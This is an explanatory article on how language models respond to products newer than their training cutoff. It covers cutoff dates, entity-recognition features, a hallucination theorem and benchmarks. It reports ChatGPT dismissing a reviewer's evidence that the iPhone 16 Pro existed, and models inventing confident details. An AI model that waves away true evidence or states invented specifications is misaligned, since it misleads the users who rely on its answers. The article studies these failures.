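# How language models respond to products newer than their training data

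## Why models meet products they were never trained on

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learns from a very large collection of text. That text contains little or nothing from after a certain date, called the model's knowledge cutoff. Companies keep releasing phones, software and AI models after that date, and people ask about them. A post-cutoff product is a real product that a company releases or announces after a given model's cutoff.

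In June 2025 Mat Gallagher, editor-in-chief of the technology magazine T3, asked ChatGPT for the best phone for a middle-aged man, and it suggested the iPhone 15 Pro or Pro Max (T3, *ChatGPT doesn't believe the iPhone 16 Pro exists*, 2025). When he asked whether there was a newer one, ChatGPT replied that the iPhone 16 was "expected in Fall 2024". Apple (2024) had announced the iPhone 16 Pro in September 2024, and Gallagher had reviewed it himself. He told ChatGPT that the phone was out and pointed to his review, but it replied that there might be "some confusion" and that the iPhone 15 series was still the latest. Asking for a picture didn't help. He then tried a simpler search, "best phone", and ChatGPT suggested the iPhone 16 series, with pictures.

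Gallagher does not name the model, but GPT-4o is a fair guess, since GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default only that August. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give June 2024 as the end of GPT-4o's training text, and at that time people expected an iPhone 16 that autumn. If the guess is right, the model's odd reply repeated a forecast that had been reasonable a year before.

### From cutoff to release, and long after

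Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that turn a question into an answer. The developer freezes the weights when training ends, so they contain nothing about later events unless the developer trains the model again. A model's memory is what it can answer from its weights alone, without search or supplied documents. Memory also becomes sparser near the end of the period the training data covers. Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models* gives July 2025 as the date of Claude Sonnet 4.5's last training text but January 2025 as the end of its most reliable knowledge, so the cutoff a developer states can be later than the one a tester would measure.

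Some of the delay before release is unavoidable, because the developer has to stop collecting data, train the model on it and test the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated the day of the model's release, covers evaluations that the company ran before deployment. The release may also come in stages. OpenAI, for example, gave GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations first and to paying ChatGPT users over the following days.

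The longest delays seem to have another cause. A new version can build on an old one, so a new version number guarantees very little about how recent the training text is. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) states that the model builds on Gemini 3.7 Flash and refers readers to the earlier model's documentation for its training data. The stated cutoff is March 2026, but Google DeepMind warns that in some domains knowledge may stop at January 2025, as in the rest of the Gemini 3 family.

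Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Opus 5* gives the model a training cutoff of May 2026 and a release date of 24 July 2026, so its newest training data was about two months old at release. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), which publishes the model's system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer or operator places before a conversation), shows that the model was still available on 9 November. The company promises not to retire it before 24 July 2027, when its training data will be almost fourteen months out of date.

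GPT-6 Astra had a wider gap at release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a cutoff of 30 April 2026, and LLM Reference's *GPT-6 Models by OpenAI* (2026) dates the release to 3 September. The following table compares these two models with a recent Google model and an older one, with each gap measured from the end of the cutoff month.

| Model | Training text ends | Release | Gap at release | In use until at least | Age of the text by then |
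|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | 24 July 2026 | about 2 months | 9 November 2026 | over 5 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | about 4 months | 7 October 2026 | over 5 months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 (some domains: January 2025) | 2 September 2026 | about 5 months (or 19) | 1 December 2026, as scheduled | 8 months (or 22) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | 17 June 2025 | about 4½ months | 30 November 2026, as scheduled | 22 months |

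Models are commonly released months after their training cutoff. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026), a guide for search marketers, puts the gap at roughly 4 to 16 months for most of that month's leading models. Marketing guides are weak evidence, but Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* supports the upper figure, with a cutoff of January 2025 and a release date of 19 May 2026.

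Old models stay in service because people have built things on them. A company whose software calls a particular model needs notice before the model is retired, and model developers give it. Google Cloud listed Gemini 2.5 Pro with a retirement date no earlier than 16 October 2026. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* records that Google deprecated the model on 2 November and scheduled requests for it to go to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 1 December. The switch brings no newer knowledge in domains where Gemini 3.8 Flash's training data also stops at January 2025. GPT-4o left ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, more than nineteen months after the end of its training text, but OpenAI made no change at that point for outside software that used it. Claude Opus 3 may be the extreme case. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* still listed it in June 2026, with training data up to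 August 2023.

Users sometimes get an older model without choosing it. When someone selects the newer Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's safeguards redirect some queries to Claude Opus 5. The same system prompt gives Opus 5 the names of Anthropic's current models, including several newer ones that it could not otherwise name.

### Five steps to an answer

Web search can supply much of the information about newer products that a model's training data lacks. A chatbot with search access reads the question, decides whether to search, writes a query, reads the results and answers. Some systems repeat the search steps several times before answering.

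The training cutoff still matters even when a model can search, because the model relies on its memory to judge whether a name is familiar and to word its queries. OpenAI said in January 2025 that fresher training data made it easier for GPT-4o to frame its web searches. Search may also be unavailable. Anthropic's *Models overview* mentions that an organisation's administrator can disable it, which leaves the model with only its memory and whatever the user pastes in.

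Gallagher's exchange probably failed at more than one of these steps. ChatGPT gave its first recommendation without sources, which suggests that it never searched. It did bring up the newer phones when he asked more plainly, so the information was available, and the wording of the question seems to have decided whether ChatGPT used it. When it replied to his review, ChatGPT either hadn't opened the review or had opened it and still answered from memory. These faults have different remedies, and T3's account doesn't show which occurred.

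### Which answers are errors

A model can respond to an unfamiliar product name in roughly four ways. It can treat the name as a mistake or a fake, state specific but unsupported details as fact (usually called hallucination), accept the product as real, or express uncertainty. Whether the response is an error depends on whether the product exists, which the model may be unable to determine from its training alone.

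| | Doubt | Invention | Acceptance | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real post-cutoff product | Error: false rejection | Error: invented details about a real product | Correct | Correct with no evidence available; error once the model has read good evidence |
| Product that does not exist | Correct | Error: false acceptance with invented details | Error: false acceptance | Correct with no evidence available; error once the model has read good evidence |

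False rejection means treating a real product, or true evidence for it, as an error or a fabrication. ChatGPT's replies to Gallagher are a clear example, and Gemini 3 later rejected genuine evidence of the current date. False acceptance means treating a non-existent product as real, or a false claim about a real product as true.

Inventing details is wrong in both rows, and a model can do it even when it is right that the product exists. The iPhone 16 Pro has a 6.3-inch display, and the Pro Max has a 6.9-inch one. A model that confidently states some other size without a source is inventing. It would also be inventing if it happened to guess the right size, because it had no basis for the answer.

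A model can land in the cells marked correct out of habit rather than good judgement. If it responds to every unfamiliar name with doubt, it will get the whole bottom row right but be useless to anyone with a new phone. A fair test therefore needs real products as well as made-up ones, since a model that accepts every name would get a perfect score on real products alone while being wrong about every fake.

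How much uncertainty a model should state can change during a conversation, depending on the evidence it has. In its prompt for Opus 5, Anthropic instructs the model, when it has no search, to neither confirm nor deny claims about events after May 2026 that it cannot verify. The same prompt includes a notice that Anthropic suspended access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026 to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. If a user asks about this, Anthropic wants the model to confirm it "accurately and matter-of-factly". The model can do so even though the suspension came after its cutoff, because the notice provides the evidence.

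Under this rule, if ChatGPT could not search, a good reply to Gallagher would have been that the iPhone 16 was expected in autumn 2024 and might well be on sale already. If it had then read his review, the same reply would have been a mistake, though a less serious one than denying the phone's release.

Good evidence that a product does *not* exist is harder to find. Suppose a user asks about "Gemini 3.5 Pro". Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company's dated list of documentation for its models, has an entry for Gemini 3.5 Flash but none for a 3.5 Pro. A model that has read the list can answer that Google DeepMind has published no documentation for a model of that name, which is more useful than saying it doesn't know. This doesn't prove that the product doesn't exist, since a company can announce a product before documenting it.

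### How products differ from news

A model has the same trouble with any event after its cutoff, such as an election result. Products are harder in a few respects, most of which involve their names.

Companies number their products, so the next name is often easy to guess, which makes both real and nonexistent products look plausible. In Apple's *iPhone User Guide*, the list of phones compatible with the iOS 27 operating system ends with the iPhone 18 Pro and 18 Pro Max but has no plain iPhone 18, which anyone extending the series from the iPhone 15, 16 and 17 would have expected. The list also has an iPhone Air, a 16e and a 17e, which counting upwards would not have predicted. Google also broke its own pattern when it named its first Gemini 4 models Argon, Carbon and Hydrogen, where earlier generations had Pro and Flash. A model that relies on such patterns could therefore accept an iPhone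 18 that isn't on the list and treat a Gemini 4 Argon that is on sale as doubtful.

Release cycles are predictable, at least for phones. Writers discuss next autumn's phone all through the spring, and their articles go into the training text. The model therefore learns about the phone, but only from rumours and forecasts that treat it as upcoming. Scheduled elections are also discussed in advance, while earthquakes are not, so products differ from other events only in degree. In AI, release cycles have become so short that several versions can come out between a model's training cutoff and its use. Google DeepMind dates its documentation for Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash to 21 July, 13 August and 2 September 2026, a span of about six weeks.

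Models also meet unfamiliar products because so many new names appear. Between 22 September and 12 November 2026, Google made eight new models generally available or otherwise released them through one developer service, by a count of the entries that Releasebot copied from Google's changelog. They included speech models, an image model and a model called Gemini Decision 1. A minor speech model may have little written about it beyond its maker's announcement and copies of it, so a language model that searches for it has far less to compare than it would for a major news event, which quickly attracts many independent reports.

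People can also benefit from publishing pages about products, even ones that do not exist yet. In May 2026 Felo AI, a search service, was inviting visitors to try "Gemini 4.0 Pro", though Google had not released any Gemini 4 model. That same month PixelMind AI's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6* reported that GPT-6 had launched with a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of 2 million tokens. OpenAI released the first GPT-6 model more than three months later, with a window of 1.05 million. It is unclear whether either site meant to deceive, but a page that uses a product's name early can attract people who search for that name.

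The GPT-6 page also shows how a false page can still mislead a model once the product it names exists. In May, a model that believed the page would have accepted a product that did not exist. From September, a product with that name existed, but the page's specification was still false. This error is harder to notice because a quick check would confirm the name.

Real products attract false claims in the same way. AIML API, a reseller of access to models, gave Gemini 3.5 Flash a knowledge cutoff of January 2026 and attributed the date to a leaked pricing page, but Google's own date is a year earlier. The marketers' guide *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* advises companies whose products came out after a model's cutoff to publish material that search will find, since waiting for the next round of training is usually slower. This is sensible advice for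 a company with a real product, but the same method would work equally well for a company that has none.

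## What happens when a model does not recognise a name

A model has to detect that a product's name is unfamiliar before it can look the product up or report that it has no information about it. Researchers have found an internal signal of this kind in several models. The signal tracks whether the model can recall facts about a name, which doesn't reliably indicate whether a new product exists.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers that it updates layer by layer. Researchers can break these lists into features, patterns that tend to appear with one recognisable kind of content, such as sport or apologies. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild each list from a few of many thousands of features. They can then turn a feature up or down while the model runs and see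 whether the answer changes.

### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested two of Google's small open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs from the Wikidata database, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and excluded the rest. They then compared how often each feature was active on the last token of known and unknown names. A few features, mostly in the middle layers, were active almost only on known names or almost only on unknown ones, and the pattern held for all four kinds of name.

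Slightly altering a famous name was enough to change which feature responded in Gemma 2 2B. The known-name feature responded to "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", while the unknown-name feature responded to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

The features also affect what the model answers. Ferrando and colleagues put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. The model declined almost every time when they turned up the unknown-name feature, and far less often when they removed that feature's direction from the weights. Turning up the known-name feature had a smaller effect, but it could make the model invent answers. With that feature turned up, the model made up an answer to a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. The unmodified model had declined the same question.

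Part of the effect seems to come from weaker recall. Some of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, pick up facts attached to a name. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one such head promotes words like "Clippers" and "Raptors". These heads attend less to unknown names, so the model has fewer facts to use in its answer. Turning up the unknown-name feature made them attend less to famous names too.

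The signal does not guarantee a sensible answer. Without any intervention, Gemma 2 2B gave "Berlin, Germany" as the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a player it did not recognise. Changing the features had weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known-name feature did not reduce refusals. The researchers also had to make changes about twice the size of the model's own representation to produce the effects. They ruled out the simpler explanation that the features only detect words that are hard to predict, because the correlation between the features and word probability never exceeded 0.07 on ordinary web text.

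### A default towards declining, in some models

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave the model a name it had no facts about, Michael Batkin, and asked which sport he plays. Without the chat format, the model completed the sentence with pickleball. In the chat format, it replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

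In the chat version, the researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that push the model towards an apology. Features that respond to the chat format switch this group on, so the model seems to decline any question by default unless it recognises something familiar. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the group. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress the group, and the model replies "Basketball".

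The results of the interventions mostly fit the proposed mechanism. When Lindsey and colleagues turned up the known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they turned those features down on the Jordan question, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical". But turning up the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and most of the interesting effects needed changes far larger than the features' normal activity. The researchers infer that they have found only part of the mechanism. They found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their published examples from those.

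Later work suggests that the default differs between models. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested three small models on 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 488 concerned matters after the training cutoff and 153 concerned obscure facts that were probably in the training text. Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B declined 147 questions, all post-cutoff. It declined none of the obscure questions and got about two thirds of them wrong. For instance, it confidently named the wrong winner of the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars. Kazei concludes that this model attempts an answer by default and declines in response to a cue about the cutoff rather than to its own ignorance. Llama 3.2 3B behaved more like Claude. It declined 97.5% of the post-cutoff questions that it failed to answer correctly, while Qwen declined a little over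 a third of those it failed to answer correctly.

Nearly every post-cutoff question in the test named a year, and almost all of Qwen's refusals began by mentioning its 2023 cutoff. Few product names contain a year, so a model that declines questions containing "2026" may still try to answer one that gives only the name of a phone released that year.

A reply that opens cautiously, for example by stating the model's cutoff date, can still end in an invented specification. Kazei took questions that Qwen had answered wrongly and pushed the model's internal state towards refusing just before the first word of the reply. At the stronger settings, nearly all the new replies opened with words typical of a refusal, but only 30% ended as refusals, and the rest gave an answer. Pushing the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers, so in those cases the model had not been refusing questions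 it could answer correctly.

The models are small, and Qwen3-1.7B graded all the answers, including its own. Many reference answers for post-cutoff questions are also unverified, but the relevant results here are the refusals, and a wrong reference answer cannot turn an attempt into a refusal.

Training after the initial stage probably explains much of the difference. When Meta trained Llama 3, it generated refusals for questions the model had been answering confidently but wrongly. Kazei finds no equivalent step in the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma, although Ferrando and colleagues quote the Gemma 2 report on the benefits of training data that encourages refusals. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which tests whether models recognise particular people, also finds that one group of models often answered "unknown" for little-known names, while another always produced a confident-looking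 biography.

### The half-familiar name

A model can recognise a name without knowing the answer to a question about it. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous deep learning paper that he did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of their co-authors, it declined to answer. Several of the known-name and known-answer features from the Jordan example were weakly active on the Karpathy question, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined that question too. It seems to have answered originally because it recognised Karpathy's name.

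A new version in a familiar product line can cause the same mistake. Suppose a model's training text stops in late 2023, soon after the iPhone 15 Pro went on sale, and someone asks it how large the iPhone 16 Pro's screen is, with no search available. The training text contains a lot about iPhones and Pro models, so "iPhone" and "Pro" probably activate features for a known product, while "16" may activate something for an unfamiliar one. If the features for the known product are stronger, they suppress the model's default of declining to answer. The attention heads that look up facts then retrieve what the weights store about the iPhone Pro, including the iPhone 15 Pro's 6.1-inch screen, and the model answers 6.1 inches.

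The right answer is 6.3 inches. The reply would be close enough to sound plausible, and the user would have no sign that it described the previous year's phone.

This example is an extrapolation from people to products, since neither team traced what happens with a new version number. "20 Angry Men" is evidence against it, because changing one number was enough to activate the unknown-name feature. Product lines may work differently. The training text contains many iPhones with different numbers, so a new number looks like the next in the series, whereas "20 Angry Men" looks like a mistake. *HalluSAE* (2026) gives some indirect support by linking internal features to errors in which one number or entity replaces another, as in the iPhone example, but this correlation doesn't show that a half-recognised name causes such errors.

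### Why new and invented names look alike

Ferrando and colleagues also tested their features on 283 songs released after the models' cutoffs. The unknown-name feature was active on most of them, and also on "Turquoise Submarine", a title no one has released.

| Model | New songs that activated the unknown-name feature | New songs that activated the known-name feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |
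| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13.4% |

The signal also missed many of the new songs, including nearly half of them in the Gemma models. The researchers acknowledge that some of the titles may have appeared in the training text. A new song can also share its title with an old one. The signal could similarly miss product names built from familiar parts.

Even a perfect version of this signal couldn't separate new products from fake ones, because the weights contain no record of products that were announced after the cutoff or made up. A model can treat the two differently only because of the form of the name or the rest of the conversation, and the form can be misleading, as with the plain iPhone 18 that is missing from Apple's list. Failing to recognise a name is therefore weak evidence that a product doesn't exist, and how weak depends on the time since the cutoff.

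### Why a model guesses

A model that has no facts about a name could always say so, but models often guess instead. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the resulting errors to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. It attributes their persistence to later training and testing.

The first part compares producing a statement with judging one. Suppose that a model had to sort statements into valid ones and plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that sorts badly must also produce errors when it writes:

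err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and m is the share of statements it would misclassify in a test where half the statements come from the training text and half are errors drawn uniformly at random. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid statements and possible errors. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it favours and their share of the training text.

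The proof classifies a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The model produces any error above this threshold fairly often, so accepting many errors means the model writes many. Rejecting many valid statements also implies that the model writes errors, though less directly. The model gives each of those statements little probability, but if it is calibrated, its total probability below the threshold must match the share of the training text that falls there. When there are far more errors than valid statements, most of that probability must go to errors. The factor of 2 appears because valid statements and errors each make up half of the test.

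A question about a person's birthday has 364 wrong dates and only two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". If a model would misjudge 30% of the test statements and δ is 0.01, at least 58% of its replies must be wrong (0.6 − 2/364 − 0.01). For facts with no pattern to learn, Kalai and colleagues derive a simpler estimate from how often each fact appears. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Many product specifications also have no pattern to learn, since nobody can work out a phone's battery capacity from its name.

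The result assumes that the training text contains no errors, though errors in real text would probably raise the error rate. It also requires miscalibration (δ) to be small. Pretraining tends to ensure this, because a model with a large δ could improve its training score by rescaling its probabilities. Later training can undo this, as with GPT-4, which was well calibrated before reinforcement learning (training that rewards preferred answers) and less so afterwards. Finally, the proof assumes that the questions in use resemble those in training. Questions about post-cutoff products do not, and Kalai and colleagues treat such shifts as a separate source of error that may raise the rate further. Their theorem therefore explains why models invent details even about things in their training text, but it applies only indirectly to newer products.

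The theorem doesn't make hallucination unavoidable, either. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed database of answers could output "I don't know" for every other question and never hallucinate. The theorem doesn't rule out such a program because it would be badly calibrated in their sense.

The 2025 paper extends a framework that two of its authors, Kalai and Vempala, published in 2024. *Innovation* (2026) observes that the earlier framework has no notion of truth beyond the documents, because it defines a fact as anything the source of the training text could contain and counts everything else as hallucination. If that source is text from before 2024, a true statement about the iPhone 16 Pro's screen would count as a hallucination. The 2025 version separates valid statements from errors whether or not they appear in the training text, so this criticism does not apply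 to its proof.

The second part of the explanation is that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose the model in the iPhone example answers 6.1 inches and has a 30% chance of being right. Guessing earns 0.3 points on average and declining earns nothing, so a developer who trains for high scores rewards the guess. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit.

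"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer in advance. If the instructions ask for an answer only when the model is more than 50% confident, a right answer would earn one point, a wrong answer would lose one, and "I don't know" would score zero. A guess with a 30% chance of being right would then lose 0.4 points on average. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer would lose nine points. The general penalty for a threshold t is t/(1 − t), which makes guessing worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds t. The paper recommends adding these penalties to the main tests, because a few specialised hallucination tests would not outweigh all the others.

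The argument that test scoring rewards guessing is convincing, but it doesn't show how much of any model's guessing the tests cause. Developers also train against guessing, as the difference between Claude 3.5 Haiku's two answers about Michael Batkin shows, and models vary widely in how often they decline to answer. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model that finds no clear answer still scores better if it guesses.

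### When the question assumes that the product exists

Users who ask about a product usually take its existence for granted, as when they ask how long its battery lasts. Linguists call such an assumption a presupposition, and say that a listener who goes along with it accommodates it. In the standard example, someone asks how old the king of France is. A listener who replies "65" accommodates the false presupposition instead of correcting it by saying that France has no king.

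*Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) tested this on the positions of German political parties, with no documents for the models to consult. To check what the models knew, the researchers asked GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B directly whether a party held a certain position. They also asked 882 loaded questions, such as whether voters had found out that the party held the opposite position. Human readers judged whether each reply rejected the false assumption, accepted it or left the matter unclear. In one case, Llama accepted that the far-right AfD opposed permanent border controls, which the party in fact supports, and reported signs that many voters were angry about it.

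Lachenmaier and colleagues found that the models struggled significantly to reject false assumptions. Their questions concern policies rather than the existence of things, and the models they tested are old, so the size of the problem for products today is uncertain. Their advice that a model should say when it can't verify an assumption still applies. Asking the model whether it knows the name is a poor substitute for verification. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a given name, it leaned towards "yes" even for names it didn't know.

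Unfamiliar names can also make a model get wrong what it otherwise gets right. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of fictional and synthetic statements on 21 open models. The fictional statements used names that the models had probably read about, as in "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", while the synthetic ones used invented names, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".

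Dies and colleagues placed 100 statements of one kind at the start of a prompt, as if they were true, and then asked a model whether a real fact was true, false or neither. They counted how often the model stopped calling a fact true after doing so without the added statements. Synthetic statements generally caused more of these reversals than fictional ones, and models often changed their answers on more than half of the facts they had originally called true. In a second version, the researchers relabelled the statements for a simple classifier that uses the models' internal representations, and synthetic statements again tended to be more disruptive.

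The experiment used an extreme prompt, a hundred invented claims in a row, and included no real names from after the models' cutoffs. If such names affect models the way invented ones do, as the song titles suggest they might, a prompt full of new product names could also make a model less reliable about the older products it knows.

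## How well models know where their knowledge ends

A model that doesn't recognise a product's name could still give a sensible answer by replying that the product may have come out after its training text ended. To do this, it needs a roughly correct estimate of its cutoff and some ability to distinguish facts it has learned from those it hasn't. Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that many models misstate their cutoff, some by years. Several of these models still decline nearly every question about later events, at least when the question contains a date.

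### Three dates for one model

Developers publish a stated cutoff for a model's training data. When asked, the model gives a self-reported cutoff, which often differs from the stated one. Researchers can also measure an effective cutoff by asking the model about events from successive months and finding where its answers get clearly worse.

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) compared these dates for 35 models, using questions about news from 2021 to 2025. The table shows seven of the models, and gives both months where a model's answers got worse in two steps.

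| Model | Stated cutoff | Self-reported cutoff | Effective cutoff | Questions declined after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
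| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |

For this version of GPT-4o, the self-reported, stated and effective cutoffs all agree. OpenAI later extended the model's training text to June 2024. At the other extreme, GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025, has a self-reported cutoff of September 2021, almost three years before its stated cutoff and two years before its effective one.

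A model's weights don't record the day training stopped, so the model has to take the date from its system prompt, later training or mentions of language models in its training text. GPT-OSS-120B may be repeating September 2021, the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5, from the many ChatGPT replies that people have posted online. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may instead have trained the model to be cautious about its knowledge. A self-reported cutoff is a poor basis for judging whether a product is too new for a model to know, and it can also mislead the model about today's date.

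The cutoff date a model reports doesn't seem to determine which questions it tries to answer. If GPT-OSS-120B had gone by the date it reported, it would have declined almost everything from late 2021 onwards. Instead, it declined 6% of the questions from before its effective cutoff and 32% of those from after it. Claude Sonnet 4 also reported a date that was too early, but it declined 95% of the questions about events after December 2024.

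These rates probably make the models look better than they would in ordinary use, because the prompt told them, as users rarely do, not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. Even with those instructions, Google's small Gemma 3 4B declined to answer only 13% of the questions from after its effective cutoff, compared with 46% for the 27B version.

### How researchers find the effective cutoff

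Researchers can estimate a model's knowledge cutoff without asking it questions by measuring its *perplexity*, which is how badly it predicts a text. Perplexity tends to be lower when the model has seen something close to the text. Cheng and colleagues (2024) measured it on dated versions of the same documents. The month with the lowest relative perplexity serves as the estimate (*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, 2026). The method requires access to the model's probabilities, which rules out most commercial models.

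Pęzik and colleagues could test commercial models because their method needed only the models' answers. They collected about 80,000 news items and used another model, DeepSeek-V3, to write about 8,400 candidate questions from them. They checked these by hand and kept 1,713, about seven for each week, that nobody could reliably have answered before the event. For example, they rejected a question about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021 because the festival falls on the same day every year.

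DeepSeek-V3 scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how closely it matched the reference answer, and its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators. An algorithm then sorted the scores by date and searched for sudden drops. Grok-4 averaged about 1.7 until late 2024, when its score fell and the share of questions it declined to answer rose from 6.5% to 77%.

A low score after some date can mean that the model has no knowledge of the period or that it declines to use what it has. Pęzik and colleagues therefore tracked refusals separately. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give an example of how a refusal might conceal knowledge. They asked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it replied that there was no public record of a specific meeting. They then added a system prompt giving its knowledge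 cutoff as November 2023, a month later than its stated cutoff, and it correctly answered that the two had met on 15 November at a summit in San Francisco.

The meeting was officially announced on 8 November, after the stated cutoff. But newspapers had discussed a possible visit in October, and Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that the model could have guessed the date. One question to one model isn't enough to tell whether it did. Still, the added sentence changed whether GPT-4o answered, even though its weights stayed the same. If the answer was a guess, the same sentence might also have led the model to confidently describe a meeting that never took place.

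*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's effective knowledge cutoff from its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The benchmark has 200 questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, all about financial news and markets in China and the United States. Each question has four options, and the model answers it three times. Li and colleagues first test whether accuracy declines over the months. They then fit a curve that starts at a high level, falls in a straight line and stays at a low level, and take the first month at the low level as the effective cutoff. They repeat the procedure on 1,000 resampled sets of questions to see how much the estimated cutoff varies.

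The results cover some of the newest models.

| Model | Stated cutoff | First month at the low level | Middle 90% of resampled dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March to July 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 (some domains: January 2025) | March 2026 | March to June 2026 |
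| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024 to April 2025 |

If a model's knowledge stopped exactly on 30 April, its first low month would be May. By that standard, GPT-6 Astra's knowledge extended about a month past its stated cutoff, and GPT-5.6 Sol's about three months past. The other three models' knowledge ended at their stated cutoffs or slightly earlier.

### Why the dates diverge

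Language models have little information about the last months before their training cutoff because people keep writing about events for years. A training set that stops in June contains far less about May than a later set would. A phone released two years before the cutoff has reviews, comparisons, repair guides and forum complaints, while one released a month before may have little beyond launch coverage.

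Claude Haiku 5.5 shows the gradual decline this would produce. Its accuracy began to fall in October 2025 and reached the low level about eight months later, in June 2026. Anthropic gives two dates for the older Claude Haiku 4.5, February 2025 for reliable knowledge and July 2025 for the end of its training data. Li and colleagues found that the model's accuracy fell from 37% in January 2025 to 27% in February, close to the 25% that guessing would give. This supports the February date only loosely, because fewer than half of the resampled sets gave exactly that month.

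A model can also give an outdated answer even when its training data includes the newer one. For a recurring fact, such as the name of the latest iPhone, the training text contains many past answers along with the current one. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* tested 18 recurring facts, each in three wordings, on small versions of OLMo 2, an open model with a cutoff around 2023. The answers did not clearly correspond to a single year.

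Pęzik and colleagues suggest another reason why some models' answers get worse in two steps. Developers may train a model on one large collection of text and later add a smaller, more recent one. For Claude Sonnet 4, this would mean full coverage until early 2023 and partial coverage until the end of 2024. But the first step comes in February 2023 for at least a dozen of the 35 models, including ones from Amazon, Meta, Mistral and Moonshot AI, and it seems unlikely that so many companies stopped collecting text in the same month. The questions may instead have become harder at that point, in which case the first step is weak evidence of how any one model was trained.

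To check whether changes in the questions explained the decline in their own test, Li and colleagues gave the same questions to four older Qwen2.5 models. The older models mostly scored near 25%, and the newer model's accuracy fell by more than theirs in all five comparisons, so changes in the questions don't explain the decline.

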